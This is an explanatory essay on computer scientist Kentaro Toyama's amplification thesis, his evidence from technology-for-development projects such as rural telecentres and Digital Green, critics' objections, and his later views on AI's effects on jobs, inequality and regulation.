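# Kentaro Toyama on AI for social good and technology in international development

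## What did Toyama conclude from his technology projects in poor communities?

Kentaro Toyama is a computer scientist who studies what digital technology can and cannot do for people in poverty. He trained in physics at Harvard and computer science at Yale, then worked for Microsoft on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. That research helped lay the groundwork for the Kinect, a motion sensor for the Xbox games console. In 2004 he moved to Bangalore, where he co-founded Microsoft Research India and started a group that built and tested technology for poor communities. He is now a professor at the University of Michigan School of Information, and his best-known work is the book *Geek Heresy* (2015). Toyama's profile lists AI's impact on society among his recent subjects, but he formed the views he is known for while working with PCs, the internet and mobile phones, years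 before generative AI.

Toyama's field, information and communication technologies for development (ICT4D), is the use and study of digital technology to reduce poverty and improve lives in poorer communities. It grew from the late 1990s. Two of its best-known products are One Laptop Per Child, a scheme to give schoolchildren in poor countries a $100 laptop, and M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by text message. Toyama came to the field as an engineer. The technology industry was greatly benefiting educated people in Bangalore, and he thought PCs and the internet could support healthcare, farming and schooling for the majority of Indians who were poor.

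### About 50 projects, few of them lasting

Toyama ran or supervised about 50 ICT4D projects, by his own count. In *On Turbocharged, Heat-Seeking, Robotic Fishing Poles*, a column for Communications of the ACM, he wrote that a few had a meaningful effect and continued in some form, including Digital Green, a non-profit that shows farming videos in villages. The vast majority ended as pilots, small temporary trials that usually get more money and expert attention than a full programme would. Researchers learned from these pilots, but little else changed. He gave much the same figure in an interview with Bergstein (2015), *Putting Technology in Its Place*, and blamed the failures mostly on the limits of local people and institutions. For example, state governments pulled teachers out of class to do other official work, and rural clinics were so poor that a laptop with a video link to a doctor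 was, in his words, "a thin, superficial change".

Neither account lists the projects or defines success, so the tally is a practitioner's judgement, not a measured failure rate. A low success rate also doesn't show that technology was the wrong tool. The political scientist Archon Fung, replying to Toyama in Boston Review's *Affirmative Action Engineering*, pointed out that most projects fail even in Silicon Valley, where skill and motivation are plentiful, and that a few successes can make up for many failures. Toyama's argument therefore depends on why the projects failed and what the successful ones had in common.

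Toyama likes to tell the story of a PC in a Bangalore basement. His lab gave the housekeepers and guards of an office building free use of the PC, which was connected to the internet, to see what they would do. After a long day's work they mostly watched Tamil films on YouTube. Aishwarya Ratan, a researcher in his group, then ran a course for them in basic word processing and spreadsheets. One security guard, who was also taking an evening class, practised data entry on the PC and left for an office job with lower starting pay but better prospects. Toyama credits the guard's secondary schooling and teachers more than the PC. This is only one man's story, and he did need a computer to practise on, but it fits the pattern Toyama came to see everywhere, that the same technology produced different results depending on who used it and who helped them.

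He also came to distrust his own experiments. He told Bergstein that several times the lab compared a group that got a technology with a group that did not, found a benefit, and concluded that the technology had helped. But the researchers had picked capable partners. A fair comparison within a well-run organisation can measure what a tool adds there but be very misleading about what it would add in a badly run one.

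### The amplification thesis

Toyama gave his fullest explanation in a 2011 conference paper, *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*. His amplification thesis, which he also calls the Law of Amplification, is that technology multiplies people's existing intent and capacity but cannot supply them where they are missing. Intent is what people and institutions want to do, and capacity is their ability to do it, through skill, education, organisation and connections. He argued against the additive view that a PC or a phone brings roughly the same benefit wherever it is used, so that handing out enough of them would make everyone better off and close the gaps between people.

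Toyama presents the idea as a synthesis of earlier work. Philip Agre, writing on the internet and politics, had argued that "the Internet changes nothing on its own, but it can amplify existing forces". On that view, it is a mistake to ask whether the internet helps democracy, because the answer depends on which forces are already at work in a country. Mark Warschauer had found in schools in the United States and abroad that computers improved teaching where a school was well run and did nothing, or some harm, where it was struggling with the basics. The earliest source is a 1970 study by Phillip Tichenor and colleagues, which found that better-off and better-educated people absorbed more from the mass media. They learned more easily, knew more to begin with, had wider social ties and were more likely to look for information. Public information campaigns could therefore widen the gap in knowledge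 even while everybody learned something. Toyama extended these findings to development work, where he concluded that technology cannot make up for the lack of a vaccination programme, a teacher or an honest official.

Toyama gives no numbers for this, but a made-up example shows the difference between adding and multiplying. Suppose two schools have capacities of 10 and 2 on some scale of how much they can teach.

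| | Strong school | Weak school | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technology | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 to 1 |
| Technology adds 5 | 15 | 7 | 8 | about 2 to 1 |
| Technology triples capacity | 30 | 6 | 24 | 5 to 1 |

Adding 5 to each school leaves the gap at 8, though the weak school catches up considerably in relative terms. Tripling widens the gap to 24, though both schools teach more than before. A school with no capacity stays at zero whatever the multiplier. Where intent is bad, technology multiplies the harm, so a head who is good at siphoning off funds and does 10 units of harm does 30 with better tools.

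Toyama claims more than multiplication alone can explain. He writes that technology makes the rich *proportionately* richer, but in the table the ratio stays at 5 to 1. For the ratio to grow, the strong school would need a larger multiplier as well as a higher starting point. Multiplication also doesn't explain why Warschauer's struggling schools gained nothing or lost ground, since a well-meaning school that starts at 2 should reach 6. In *Kentaro Toyama Responds*, his reply to the Boston Review critics, Toyama quotes Warschauer's plausible explanation that buying equipment can draw attention away from things a poor school needs more.

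### Why the better-off get more out of it

Three mechanisms in Toyama's paper help to explain why the multiplier itself might differ from person to person.

Differential access is the familiar digital divide. Technology costs money to buy, run, repair and replace. Companies also design for customers who can pay, so hardware suits air-conditioned offices and software comes in the languages of large, rich markets. Africa has some 2,000 languages, but in 2011 almost all the software in use there was in European languages. People don't buy products that don't suit them, and because they don't buy, companies don't design for them. A government or charity can break this circle by giving the technology away, but inequalities among the users remain.

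Differential capacity refers to differences in what people can do with the same machine. Toyama asks his readers, who were academics at an information-science conference, to imagine that one of them and a very poor farmer from a remote village each have 24 hours to raise as much money as they can for a charity, using only an internet-connected PC. The academic would surely raise more, thanks to education, contacts, confidence and organising skill. Since the computers are identical, the difference must come from the people. But the farmer might well raise more with the PC than without it, so the thought experiment does not show that the PC is worthless to the farmer. It also uses a task that favours academics with rich friends.

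Differential motivation concerns what people want from technology once they have it. Field researchers repeatedly found that villagers with a new PC used it for games, films and pornography rather than language lessons or accounting tutorials. Toyama says he is not blaming the poor, and notes that well-paid office workers do not spend their evenings on career advice either. Someone who grows up on a half-acre farm, where pests, weather and the local seed merchant decide the harvest, may reasonably learn that effort makes little difference. But if nearly everyone prefers entertainment, the mechanism also depends on successful people being more likely to have habits of self-improvement. His evidence for this is weaker than his evidence on access or capacity, because he relies on the experience of development workers, chiefly Deep Joshi, co-founder of the Indian non-profit PRADAN.

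### Telecentres

Toyama's main case is the village telecentre, the big hope of ICT4D in the early 2000s. A telecentre, or rural kiosk, is a room with one or more shared computers, usually online, which a charity, company or government sets up in a poor community to speed its development. Promoters talked of a "bouquet of services" in which distance learning would reach every child, doctors would see patients by video, and villagers would get official papers without paying bribes. One paper suggested that telecentres could double rural incomes, and several people called for one in each of India's 640,000 villages. There were real successes. A farmer in south India saved an okra crop worth over $100 to him after a video call with a university expert, and an operator in the north tripled his income by opening a computer-training centre.

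The general record was much worse. In *Review of Research on Rural PC Kiosks*, Kuriyan and Toyama (2007) combined three years of fieldwork, mostly in India, with surveys of 300 kiosks, interviews with 100 operators and visits to 200 sites. They warn that their samples had some bias. At some kiosks that offered a range of services, less than 10% of use was for development services such as government, farming and health. Digital photography, desktop publishing and games were far more popular. Where kiosks ran as ordinary businesses, most customers were educated, fairly well-off young men.

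One problem was that information was seldom what villagers lacked most. A price list is of little use to a farmer who cannot get his crop to the better market, and a video consultation does not provide drugs, surgery or a way to reach the hospital. Kuriyan and Toyama concluded that the real innovation of e-Choupal, the most admired Indian scheme, owned by the conglomerate ITC, was its modern weighing stations, where farmers could sell grain and get paid on the spot. The kiosks mainly advertised the stations, and computing contributed "next to zero".

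Toyama also cites an estimate that a typical rural telecentre cost over $100 a month to run, which most could not raise. Kendall and Singh (2006), in *Internet Kiosks in Rural India*, obtained accounts for 74 of the more than 1,000 kiosks then in the n-Logue franchise. Average revenue was 3,380 rupees a month, or about $77. They put costs at 1,000 to 2,000 rupees a month, well below Toyama's figure, but the operator was still left with about a dollar a day.

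Many kiosks closed. Best and Kumar (2008), in *Sustainability Failures of Rural Telecenters*, followed 36 privately owned centres in Tamil Nadu that opened between late 2001 and early 2004, also under n-Logue. By May 2005, 32 of them had shut, and 85% of the operators interviewed named finances as a major cause. Most of 42 centres run by a local non-profit in the same area stayed open over the same period. This comparison gives Toyama some support, since the most obvious difference between the two groups was the institution behind the computers. But Kuriyan and Toyama observe that outside funders usually subsidise the kiosks that non-profits supervise, so those centres may have survived on grants as much as on good management. More recently, ITU (2026), the United Nations telecommunications agency, credits telecentres and community networks with helping remote communities but still calls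 sustainability a key challenge.

Toyama says in the 2011 paper that the best single predictor of a telecentre's success was a capable, motivated person with a stake in it, someone who would find funds, seek out training and attract customers. He calls such a person necessary but not sufficient. The earlier fieldwork with Kuriyan had similar findings. Good operators were curious about technology, had an instinct for marketing, often had ties to a city and were willing to support the kiosk with another business. Weaker ones tended to expect the PC to provide a living by itself.

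Two findings from the fieldwork fit the thesis less well. In one Karnataka village, farm labourers who earned 40 to 50 rupees a day were paying up to 1,500 rupees, a month's wages or more, for their children's three-month computer course. In Kendall and Singh's accounts, too, online learning was the top earner in 137 of the 444 monthly returns, slightly ahead of games at 124. Poor villagers were evidently motivated to invest in education when they thought it would lead to a better job. The second finding comes from the Warana district of Maharashtra, where a sugarcane cooperative ran PC kiosks in 53 villages, mainly to tell its member farmers about their harvest and sales. When Toyama's team replaced the PCs with mobile phones in seven of the villages, the service became cheaper and quicker, and after six months users preferred it. As the thesis requires, there was already a cooperative for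 the technology to amplify, but a better-chosen device made a visible difference without any change in the cooperative or the farmers.

### Can anyone test it?

This kind of claim can easily become circular. An observer can usually find capable people behind a project that succeeded, and conclude that intent or capacity was missing from one that failed. Toyama's accounts of success do sometimes reason backwards from the outcome in this way. When the economist Jenny Aker described how mobile phones had helped adults in Niger learn to read, Toyama answered that the phones had magnified an intensive eight-month literacy course by Catholic Relief Services. He said M-PESA had amplified an existing custom of sending money home to the village. Both explanations may well be right, and the literacy course in particular could be observed before the phones arrived. But almost any success has some custom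 or organisation behind it, so a critic can fairly ask what would count as a counterexample.

The telecentre research has the same weakness. Kuriyan and Toyama based their description of a good operator on kiosks that were already doing well. Best and Kumar found that the owner's satisfaction with n-Logue's support best explained how long a centre lasted, with satisfied owners keeping going for about a year longer on average. Good support may have kept centres open, or owners of failing centres may have grown unhappy with the company. Best and Kumar also found that centres stayed open longer if their owners already had some computer training or if they employed a separate trained operator. This finding is more useful because the training came before the centre succeeded or failed.

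Fung raised a deeper objection in Boston Review. He agreed that technology amplifies motives and abilities, but denied that anyone can understand those apart from a particular technology. His three-year-old son, for example, could find and play his favourite game on an iPhone. An easier interface in effect gives people a capacity they did not have, and they may discover what they want only after trying the device. If that is right, no single quantity called "capacity" exists beforehand for the technology to multiply.

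The way out of the circle is to measure capacity before the technology arrives. For schools, that could mean past exam results, teacher attendance and the training of the head. Researchers would then run a randomised trial, an experiment that assigns schools to the programme by chance, so that they can credit differences in outcome to it, and would include weak schools as well as strong ones. Write *T* for having the technology (1 or 0) and *C* for the capacity measured beforehand:

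outcome = *a* + *b·T* + *c·C* + *d·(T × C)*

On the additive view, every school gains the same amount, so *b* is positive and *d* is about zero. If Toyama is right, the gain grows with capacity and a school with no capacity gains nothing, so *b* is about zero and *d* is positive. A negative *d* would mean that weak schools gain most, which would be strong evidence against his view. The researchers would have to choose the scale in advance, because a technology that triples every school's score looks like a multiplier in raw points but a fixed addition in logarithms.

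Kendall and Singh come closest to this among the telecentre studies, because they recorded operators' traits separately from revenue. In the published version, *Performance of Internet Kiosks in Rural India* (2012), they report that the operator's education and gender made no significant difference to revenue, while age, caste and location did. In the main estimate of the 2006 working paper, operators from disadvantaged castes earned about 1,140 rupees a month less than others, a third of average revenue. Kendall and Singh suggest that people of higher standing may have better networks for finding customers. The result counts against Toyama if capacity means schooling but supports him if it means connections, so he would need to define capacity more precisely before evidence could refute his thesis.

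The result on schooling is weak. Only five of the 74 operators had not finished high school, and n-Logue screened and trained everyone it took on, which may have made up for missing education. Kendall and Singh could not observe effort, the quality Toyama cares about most. They left the one kiosk with exceptionally high revenue out of the main analysis because it strongly affected the results. They also had no villages without a kiosk for comparison, so they could estimate the effect of the operator's traits (*c*) but not whether those traits changed what the technology contributed (*d*).

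Toyama's best experimental support comes from schools. He cites the economist Leigh Linden, who ran randomised trials of PCs in India and Colombia. Computers helped pupils when they supplemented a teacher's lessons, but set them back when they replaced the teacher. A large-scale programme had little effect, apparently because teachers did not incorporate the computers into their lessons. These findings bear directly on the claim that technology cannot substitute for people, and they do not depend on judging afterwards who was capable. But they compare ways of using a computer, so they do not show whether a strong school gains more than a weak one from the same use.

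## Why does he favour building people and institutions over scaling technology?

Toyama's advice on what charities and governments should fund goes beyond his amplification thesis, which describes how technology works. In his closing reply to a 2010 Boston Review forum, where economists and technologists had responded to his essay on technology and poverty, he told funders to "invest first in the factor that is most lacking". He thought the poorest countries most lacked human capital, meaning people's education and skills. He put better school administration and reliable clinic staff ahead of information technology.

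Treating amplification as multiplication gives this rule some support. In an invented example, a health service has 2 units of staff capacity and 6 units of equipment, and its results are the product, 12. Adding one unit of capacity raises the product to 18, while adding one unit of equipment raises it only to 14. But this comparison assumes that both units cost the same. If one unit of capacity costs as much as four units of equipment, the equipment is the better purchase, because it raises the product to 20 (2 × 10). So a funder can accept the amplification thesis and still disagree with Toyama about what to buy.

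### The myth of scale

Toyama agrees that spreading technology is usually easier than building people and institutions, and he thinks this misleads funders. He uses "the myth of scale" for the belief that spreading a well-designed technology widely will by itself solve a social problem. He calls the myth "seductive" and writes that buying 100,000 PCs is much less painful than giving 100,000 children a real education, and that running a health hotline by text message is easier than convincing people to boil their water. A funder can count PCs and text messages within months, but may wait years to find out whether children have learned anything or families have changed their habits.

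The mobile phone was the great success in scaling technology at the time, with over 4.5 billion active accounts in 2009. In *Can Technology End Poverty?*, Toyama (2010) accepted research by the economists Robert Jensen and Jenny Aker showing that phones made some markets more efficient, but he denied that heavy use proved a benefit. He cited rickshaw pullers on a dollar a day who were paying to change their ring tones, and households observed by a researcher in Uganda that put talk time ahead of nutrition and clean water.

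Toyama also worried about what the money could have bought instead. In a blog post of excerpts from his *Boston Review* essay, published under the pen name the Jester, he noted that One Laptop Per Child had expected governments to spend $100 million on a minimum order of a million laptops. The head of the UN telecommunications agency wanted governments to treat the internet as basic infrastructure, like roads and water. Toyama answered that in a very poor country, the internet would compete with roads and sanitation for the same money.

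Some funders hoped to escape that competition with projects that paid for themselves. The Jester (2011), in *ICT or Development*, thought this was very difficult. He described the subsidised Akshaya telecentres in Kerala, where very few owners both made money and helped poorer customers. Most either made money from richer customers or helped poorer ones and made little.

### Why a good pilot may not travel

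A pilot tests a technology together with the people who run it. In his review of Toyama's book *Geek Heresy*, Jim Fruchterman, founder of the technology non-profit Benetech, explains that pilots often have the best partners and programme staff. A programme that goes to scale has to work through many ordinary partners, such as schools, and a lot of them lack the people to use the technology well.

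Suppose a technology triples whatever a school can do. In pilot schools with a capacity of 10 points, it adds 20 points per school. If the average school in the country has a capacity of 4, the national programme adds only 8 per school. A funder who expected 20 will call the programme a disappointment, although the technology is as good as it was in the pilot.

*Geek Heresy* supports this caution with the "Iron Law of Evaluation", a rule of thumb from the sociologist Peter Rossi. As quoted in Chief Organizer's *Popping the Bubble on Tech Utopians and the Law of Amplification* (2015), the law is that the expected value of any net impact assessment of a large-scale social programme is zero. This means that careful evaluations of big programmes find, on average, no benefit beyond what would have happened anyway. The law is also a problem for Toyama, because a national scheme to train teachers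 or mentor young people is a large-scale social programme too. It gives no reason to expect such a scheme to do better than a national scheme to distribute laptops.

### Packaged interventions, trials and targets

The book extends the argument well beyond computers. Toyama defines a packaged intervention as any gadget, policy or idea that offers an "easily replicable partial solution" to a social problem, in a passage quoted in Aidnography's *Geek Heresy (book review)* (2015). Gorman, in *Book Review*, gives microcredit and school vouchers as examples. Fruchterman's list of the book's targets also includes elections, vaccines and conditional cash transfers, which pay families for things like keeping children in school. The word "partial" is important because these interventions depend on things they don't supply. A small loan, for example, may be useful only to someone who already has a business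 worth expanding.

Toyama accepts evidence from randomised trials, although he is often taken for an opponent of them and Fruchterman notes that he calls their proponents "randomistas". In the forum he agreed with the economist Dean Karlan that impact evaluations are important, and he used Linden's randomised trials of school computers to support his own argument. He questions how far a trial's results apply elsewhere. According to Chief Organizer, the book points out that results depend heavily on local partners' years of experience, good staff and competence.

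His lab's own comparisons had the same weakness, and random assignment does not fix it. A trial needs a partner that can follow a plan and keep good records, which probably rules out many of the weak organisations that a national programme would have to use.

One remedy is to run more trials. A commenter on Fruchterman's review proposed that after a programme succeeds in Kenya, researchers should work with good people in South Sudan to adapt it and test it again there. The commenter complained that Toyama would credit any success to the good people and reject the trial's result. Researchers could address that complaint by testing the programme with ordinary organisations as well as strong ones.

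Toyama objects to making measurability a condition of support. He complains that "novel, measurable, large-scale" packaged interventions dominate people's ideas of social change. Fruchterman's list includes the "fetish of school testing" under No Child Left Behind, the American law that judged schools by test scores. Toyama most wants to see intrinsic growth, which he defines as progress in intention, discernment and self-control. This is hard to measure, so a funder who pays only for what can be measured within a grant period will tend to neglect it.

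Without some measure, nobody can tell whether a mentoring scheme has built any discernment. Gawain Kripke, in Oxfam's *Geek Heresy, by Kentaro Toyama*, wanted more practical guidance on this, including how to assess the human and institutional setting and what to do differently in different places.

### What he would do instead

Toyama noticed a contradiction at Microsoft, described in an extract from the book that the economist Blattman reproduced. Executives told employees "You are our greatest asset!" while the company told customers in its marketing that their greatest asset was Microsoft's technology. He thinks development agencies should treat poor communities the way Microsoft treated its own staff. His three rules, as Fruchterman gives them, are to find or build human forces that share your goals, to use packaged interventions to amplify those forces, and to avoid handing out the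 packages indiscriminately. Technology still has a place once the right people are there to use it.

In his column for Communications of the ACM, he drew on the proverb about teaching someone to fish. Giving them a "turbo-charged, heat-seeking, robotic fishing pole" instead would leave them to maintain and upgrade it, which is probably at least as hard as fishing. He also asked readers whether they would rather lose all their electronic devices or all their education, experience and contacts. On his blog, writing as the Jester, he posed a similar choice, in which a genie offers every poor person either free access to all the digital technology of the next decade or the mental equivalent of a first-rate degree. Most people would surely choose the degree. But the thought experiment treats the two options as costing the same, while a real funder has to ask how many phones or PCs the money for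 one degree would buy.

Toyama's small-scale example is the Bangalore basement PC, part of a project named Kelsa+. Staff mostly used its free internet access for films until Aishwarya Ratan taught them to use office software. Ratan recognised that they valued the films, but she was influenced by the economist Amartya Sen, who holds that development should expand what people are able to do, and she thought access alone fell short of that. The order of events supports Toyama's argument, since the PC was there all along and some staff changed how they used it only after the lessons. However, this is a before-and-after account of people who chose to take part, and Toyama's column gives no figures for how many benefited.

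Ashesi University, a private college in Ghana, is a much larger undertaking. Patrick Awuah left a successful career as a program manager in the United States to found it, and Toyama took leave from his job to teach calculus there in its first year. Within ten years it had a new campus for over 400 students of business, computer science and information systems. Many graduates went on to write software for Ghanaian companies or run start-ups. Toyama sees them as producers of technology, and he thinks producers are better protected against poverty in the long term than people who only consume it. But university students have already had more schooling than most poor people, so Ashesi is better evidence for training a country's engineers and managers than for directly helping its poorest villages.

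Digital Green is his best case for using technology. Long before it had an AI adviser, it began by filming local farmers sharing advice on planting or animals and showing the videos in villages. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Geek Heresy* notes that facilitators were there in person. Toyama told Bergstein that his team was careful not to replace the existing extension system, the service that sends advisers to farmers. The videos amplified the work of advisers who already knew farming, were willing to talk to farmers and got on with them.

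In his Boston Review essay, Toyama reported that Digital Green was ten times more cost-effective than extension without technology at persuading farmers to adopt good practices. He oversaw the project, and the figure is for adoption, so it doesn't show how much harvests or incomes rose. His own warning about capable partners also applies here. But if the figure is even roughly right, it complicates his advice on spending, because where decent advisers are already at work, a dollar spent adding video to their visits would achieve far more than a dollar spent on more visits without it.

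Toyama argues that such advisers are scarce. In a passage that the World Bank's *Technophiles, beware* highlighted, he wrote that Digital Green's spread is limited by the number of groups already doing good extension work, not by camcorders. Where there are few such groups, somebody has to build them first.

Building intent can sometimes be quick. The Jester praised a campaign in the Indian state of Haryana with the slogan "No Toilet, No Bride", which made families want toilets so that they could find wives for their sons. Earlier efforts, which concentrated on subsidies and lower costs, had failed. Haryana apparently built 1.4 million toilets in two years, partly in response to the campaign. Toyama used the story to argue that creating demand often matters more than designing the right gadget. The story also suggests that changing social attitudes on a large scale is sometimes easier than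 his comparison with buying PCs implies.

### Objections to his priorities

Christine Zhenwei Qiang, replying in Boston Review, credited technological progress with helping to cut absolute poverty in developing countries from 29% in 1990 to 18% in 2004. She added that East and South Asia had advanced quickly in digital technology and grown fast, while Africa and Latin America had lagged in both. Toyama answered that poverty in the United States had stayed at around 13% through four decades of astonishing innovation. Neither comparison shows how much technology affected poverty, because nobody knows what poverty would have been without it. Aker made that point about Niger, where poverty and mobile coverage had risen together. Qiang's figures are also compatible with the amplification thesis, under which technology should most help countries with strong institutions.

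Qiang's better argument is that countries should start using digital technology now and invest in skills at the same time. She regards it as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity, which raises productivity across the economy once people have learned how to use it. That learning takes years, and countries that wait until they have the capacity could lose that time.

Toyama's best reply, which doesn't depend on amplification, is that development money should go to things that markets have difficulty providing, such as universal education and healthcare, farm advice and better government. Companies were already selling phones to the poor, and he had no wish to stop them. This is a good argument against subsidising phones that people will buy anyway, but a much weaker one against funding a tool like Digital Green's videos, which a poor farmer is unlikely to pay for.

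Archon Fung argued that a few big successes can make up for many failures in technology projects, as in baseball, where runs matter more than the batting average. In *Baseball Analogies*, the Jester objected that Fung's comparison made development workers the batters and left out poor people. He preferred to ask whether a better bat closes the gap between good and bad players. In his view, a better bat helps good players more, and malnourished players who have never seen the game need food and batting lessons.

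This reply shifts from the total benefit to the gap. A funder could accept that the gap will widen and still back 50 projects in the hope that one will succeed as M-PESA did. Whether that is a good bet depends on how much good the rare success does. In *ICT or Development*, Toyama conceded that phone calls and M-PESA would be "valid – and powerful – counterexamples" to his doubts about profiting while helping the poor if their net effect proved conclusively positive, but he thought the evidence was still incomplete.

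Fung also proposed "affirmative-action engineering", which means deliberately designing technology for the disadvantaged. His example in Boston Review was Ushahidi, a platform that let ordinary Kenyans report and map election violence. Toyama replied that logging complaints online achieves nothing if the government has neither the intention nor the budget to deal with them. He also doubted that technology for the poor could close gaps, since the rich would have better versions. A treadle pump helps a small farmer, but wealthier people already eat food grown with far more sophisticated irrigation.

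Fruchterman's most developed criticism is that the book portrays social entrepreneurs as rapacious businessmen, even though the founders it holds up as models, including Awuah, are what everyone else calls social entrepreneurs. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it shows that Toyama doesn't object to ambitious founders with new ideas, as long as they are building schools and organisations.

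### Objections to the amplification thesis

Karlan agreed with nearly everything in the essay, but he raised one serious caveat in Boston Review. He argued that some interventions may work whatever the intentions or competence of the body that introduces them. He cited services that spread price information, which studies by Jensen and Aker had found valuable, and suggested that funders look harder for such "self-enacting" programmes, even if they are exceptions. In his closing reply, Toyama said that phones had increased efficiency in some contexts, but that the effects were limited and the examples few. This addresses how common such cases are. He could add that phones amplified traders' existing wish for a better price, and he would probably be right. But the traders needed no well-run charity or ministry behind them, so his advice to build institutions first would not apply.

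Aker's evidence in Boston Review is more damaging because it concerns who gains most. In her literacy project in Niger, women had much less education than men but learned faster with mobile phones. She explained that men could practise reading and writing when they travelled outside the village, so a phone added less for them. For the women, the phone made up for something they lacked, which Toyama says technology cannot do.

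He replied that the phones had magnified an intensive literacy course. That explains why the project worked, but not why the women gained more. The thesis may still hold for institutions, since the men and women took the same good course. It looks doubtful for individuals, at least if capacity means education. But one comparison of men and women in one project is not conclusive, because their lives differ in many other ways.

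Aker also questioned how Toyama measures inequality. Toyama had claimed that the rich get proportionately richer. Suppose, however, that a mobile money service brings a well-off person $500 a month and a farmer $10, and that those sums are 25% and 80% of their incomes. Most of the benefit comes from relatives who send the money, but the hypothetical example shows that a technology can widen the gap in dollars while helping the poor proportionately more.

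Pedro Ferreira, a reader of Toyama's blog, raised a different objection. A society contains conflicting intentions, such as those of a militia and of the people it oppresses, and a technology that strengthens one side can change what the society as a whole intends. Intent would then be partly a result of the technology, so Toyama could not treat it as a fixed quantity that technology multiplies.

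Vaccines are the hardest case for Toyama's view. Fruchterman lists them, along with randomised trials, among the subjects on which Toyama overreaches, "sometimes to the point of being just wrong", but he doesn't argue either point. In *Baseball Analogies*, Toyama had already cited a World Health Organization estimate that 1.4 million children under five die of vaccine-preventable diseases. He wrote that the vaccines exist but the intent and capacity to deliver them are deficient. This is hard to dispute as an account of delivery, since vaccines don't protect children who never receive them.

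Once a nurse has given the injection, however, the child needs no education, contacts or motivation to benefit. Toyama acknowledged this in a 2011 post, writing that education is very unlike a vaccine, "which works automatically after injection". A poor child in a crowded settlement may well gain more from a vaccine than a rich child, because the poor child is more likely to catch the disease and die from it. Toyama's thesis therefore applies to getting vaccines to children, but not to their effect once injected.

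Kripke's complaint that the book doesn't distinguish between technologies matters here, because they differ greatly in how much users must do to benefit from them. Toyama, writing as the Jester, made this distinction himself when he said that it takes a lot more to get value from information technology than from roads, electricity or running water.

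## What has Toyama said about AI?

Toyama doubts that AI will solve social problems, although he has said since early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, that machines will match and then exceed human intelligence. He has set out his views mainly in short essays, interviews and talks, so they are less developed than his work on poverty. His early comments were mostly about jobs and inequality. By 2026 he was more worried about what people lose when they rely on machines.

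### Machines that can do the work

Early in 2023 Toyama wrote part of a panel article for The Conversation, with Lynne Parker and three other researchers. He wrote that research on animals had disproved the belief that only humans used tools, formed teams or passed on culture. Machines had likewise taken over mental tasks one by one, from the first adding machine in 1623 to a computer-generated work that had recently won an art contest. He believed that the singularity, the moment when computers meet and exceed human intelligence, was "on the horizon".

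Toyama expected the effect on jobs to depend on whether customers care who does the work. People still follow human chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But few magazine readers care whether a person or a computer drew an article's illustration. He expected many fields to end up in between, like manufacturing, where robots do much of the work, some people oversee them, and people still buy handmade goods. He thought it "almost certain" that more jobs would vanish, that the remaining creative workers would be fewer and richer, and that the owners of the technology would become "the new mega-rich".

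In September 2023, he connected this forecast to amplification in *AI in Arts and Entertainment*, a debate with Abramovitch, Hervey and colleagues on the website Divided We Fall. He wrote that ChatGPT "helps honest writers brainstorm and helps bad students cheat", and that face recognition helps responsible police departments catch suspects but misleads sloppy officials into arresting innocent people. On work, he noted that owners in American manufacturing had historically tried to replace workers with machines, and he expected AI to amplify the same intention.

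Toyama dismissed the hope that AI will merely assist workers. If one person with AI can do the work of ten, he argued, the company no longer needs the other nine. This is true only if the company can't sell more work. If AI makes illustrators ten times as productive, and pictures become so cheap that customers order five times as many, five of every ten illustrators keep their jobs. If orders rise tenfold, all ten do. Juan Noguera, an industrial designer in the same debate, gave the example of the sewing machine, which made good clothes cheaper without making tailors obsolete.

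Toyama answered that AI "will increasingly do everything a person can", so machines could draw the extra pictures too. This answer relies on a forecast of AI's abilities. The amplification thesis explains why employers would use AI to replace people, but it can't show that the machines will be good enough. The forecast is also in some tension with the thesis, because a machine that does an illustrator's whole job supplies a capacity that its buyer may have lacked.

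Toyama wanted law, culture and social norms to change the human forces behind a troublesome technology, and advised against looking for solutions "in technology itself". He supported the striking members of the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, because he thought employers would replace people unless a contract, a law or an outright ban stopped them. He also saw a longer-term opportunity, asking "why does anyone need to work for a living?" if machines can do the productive work.

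*Toyama: AI amplifies the good and the bad in society* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information notice publicising the essay, includes a gloomier line that is not in the essay: "Are we doomed? Probably. But not inevitably".

### AI for social good by name

Toyama has said very little about AI for social good by name. His most direct statement is a one-paragraph abstract for an October 2024 talk, *What Good is AI for Good?*, at Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society. He wrote that advances in AI had renewed hopes of using computers to cure disease, rein in climate change, improve education and reduce poverty, but that many earlier digital technologies had fallen short of such promises. He suggested that the Law of Amplification explains their mixed results and can help predict where AI will and will not help. The abstract mentions recommendations for people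 who want AI to do good, but does not list them.

He had made a more specific prediction about farming a year earlier, in the abstract of a keynote for ICTforAg, an online conference on digital technology in agriculture. He expected that if global economic systems stayed largely as they are, AI would make well-resourced farms more efficient but have "little direct impact on low-income smallholder farming". He wrote that the bottleneck for smallholders is "severe financial, physical, and absorptive constraints". A smallholder may, for example, lack the money for fertiliser, the water to grow a better crop, or the time and schooling to act on advice.

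Researchers can test this prediction. If a trial found that AI advice alone raised poor farmers' incomes, it would count against it. Toyama was a founding board member of Digital Green, the farm-video non-profit, so he was not dismissing digital advice in general. His prediction is also limited to direct effects, and AI could affect poor families indirectly. If it makes large farms more efficient, food prices may fall, which would help poor families who buy food and hurt those who sell it.

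The Conversation's *Three AI experts on how access to ChatGPT-style tech ...* (2023) paraphrases Toyama as being open, in a March 2023 podcast, to the idea that AI would be an excellent tool in a system already trying to improve equality. But he said that today's human forces "are aligned in a way that the rich get richer". Both statements are consistent with amplification, which predicts good results wherever capable people want them. His pessimism about AI comes from his view of the people and institutions that will control it.

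### Regulation and the AI companies

In a June 2023 podcast, Toyama compared AI to nuclear power and said that "we desperately need regulation", according to a summary by the University of Michigan School of Information, *Challenges and opportunities for AI* (2023). He saw as many potential bad outcomes as good ones.

In *AI is here* (Susarla, Fiesler and Toyama, 2024), a set of forecasts for the new year, Toyama was scathing about the AI industry. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were among those warning most loudly about AI, yet they kept building more powerful versions of it. "They're like arsonists calling in the blaze they stoked themselves," Toyama wrote. He most hoped that 2024 would bring stronger national and international regulation.

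He later gave a more sympathetic explanation in a September 2025 episode of The Curious Advantage, a podcast about curiosity in business. No company wants to "unilaterally disarm" and fall behind its rivals, he said, but companies generally accept rules that apply to everyone. If so, an executive can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Countries face the same problem. Americans worry about losing ground to China. Because no world government can bind both countries, Toyama thought diplomats would have to work out common rules.

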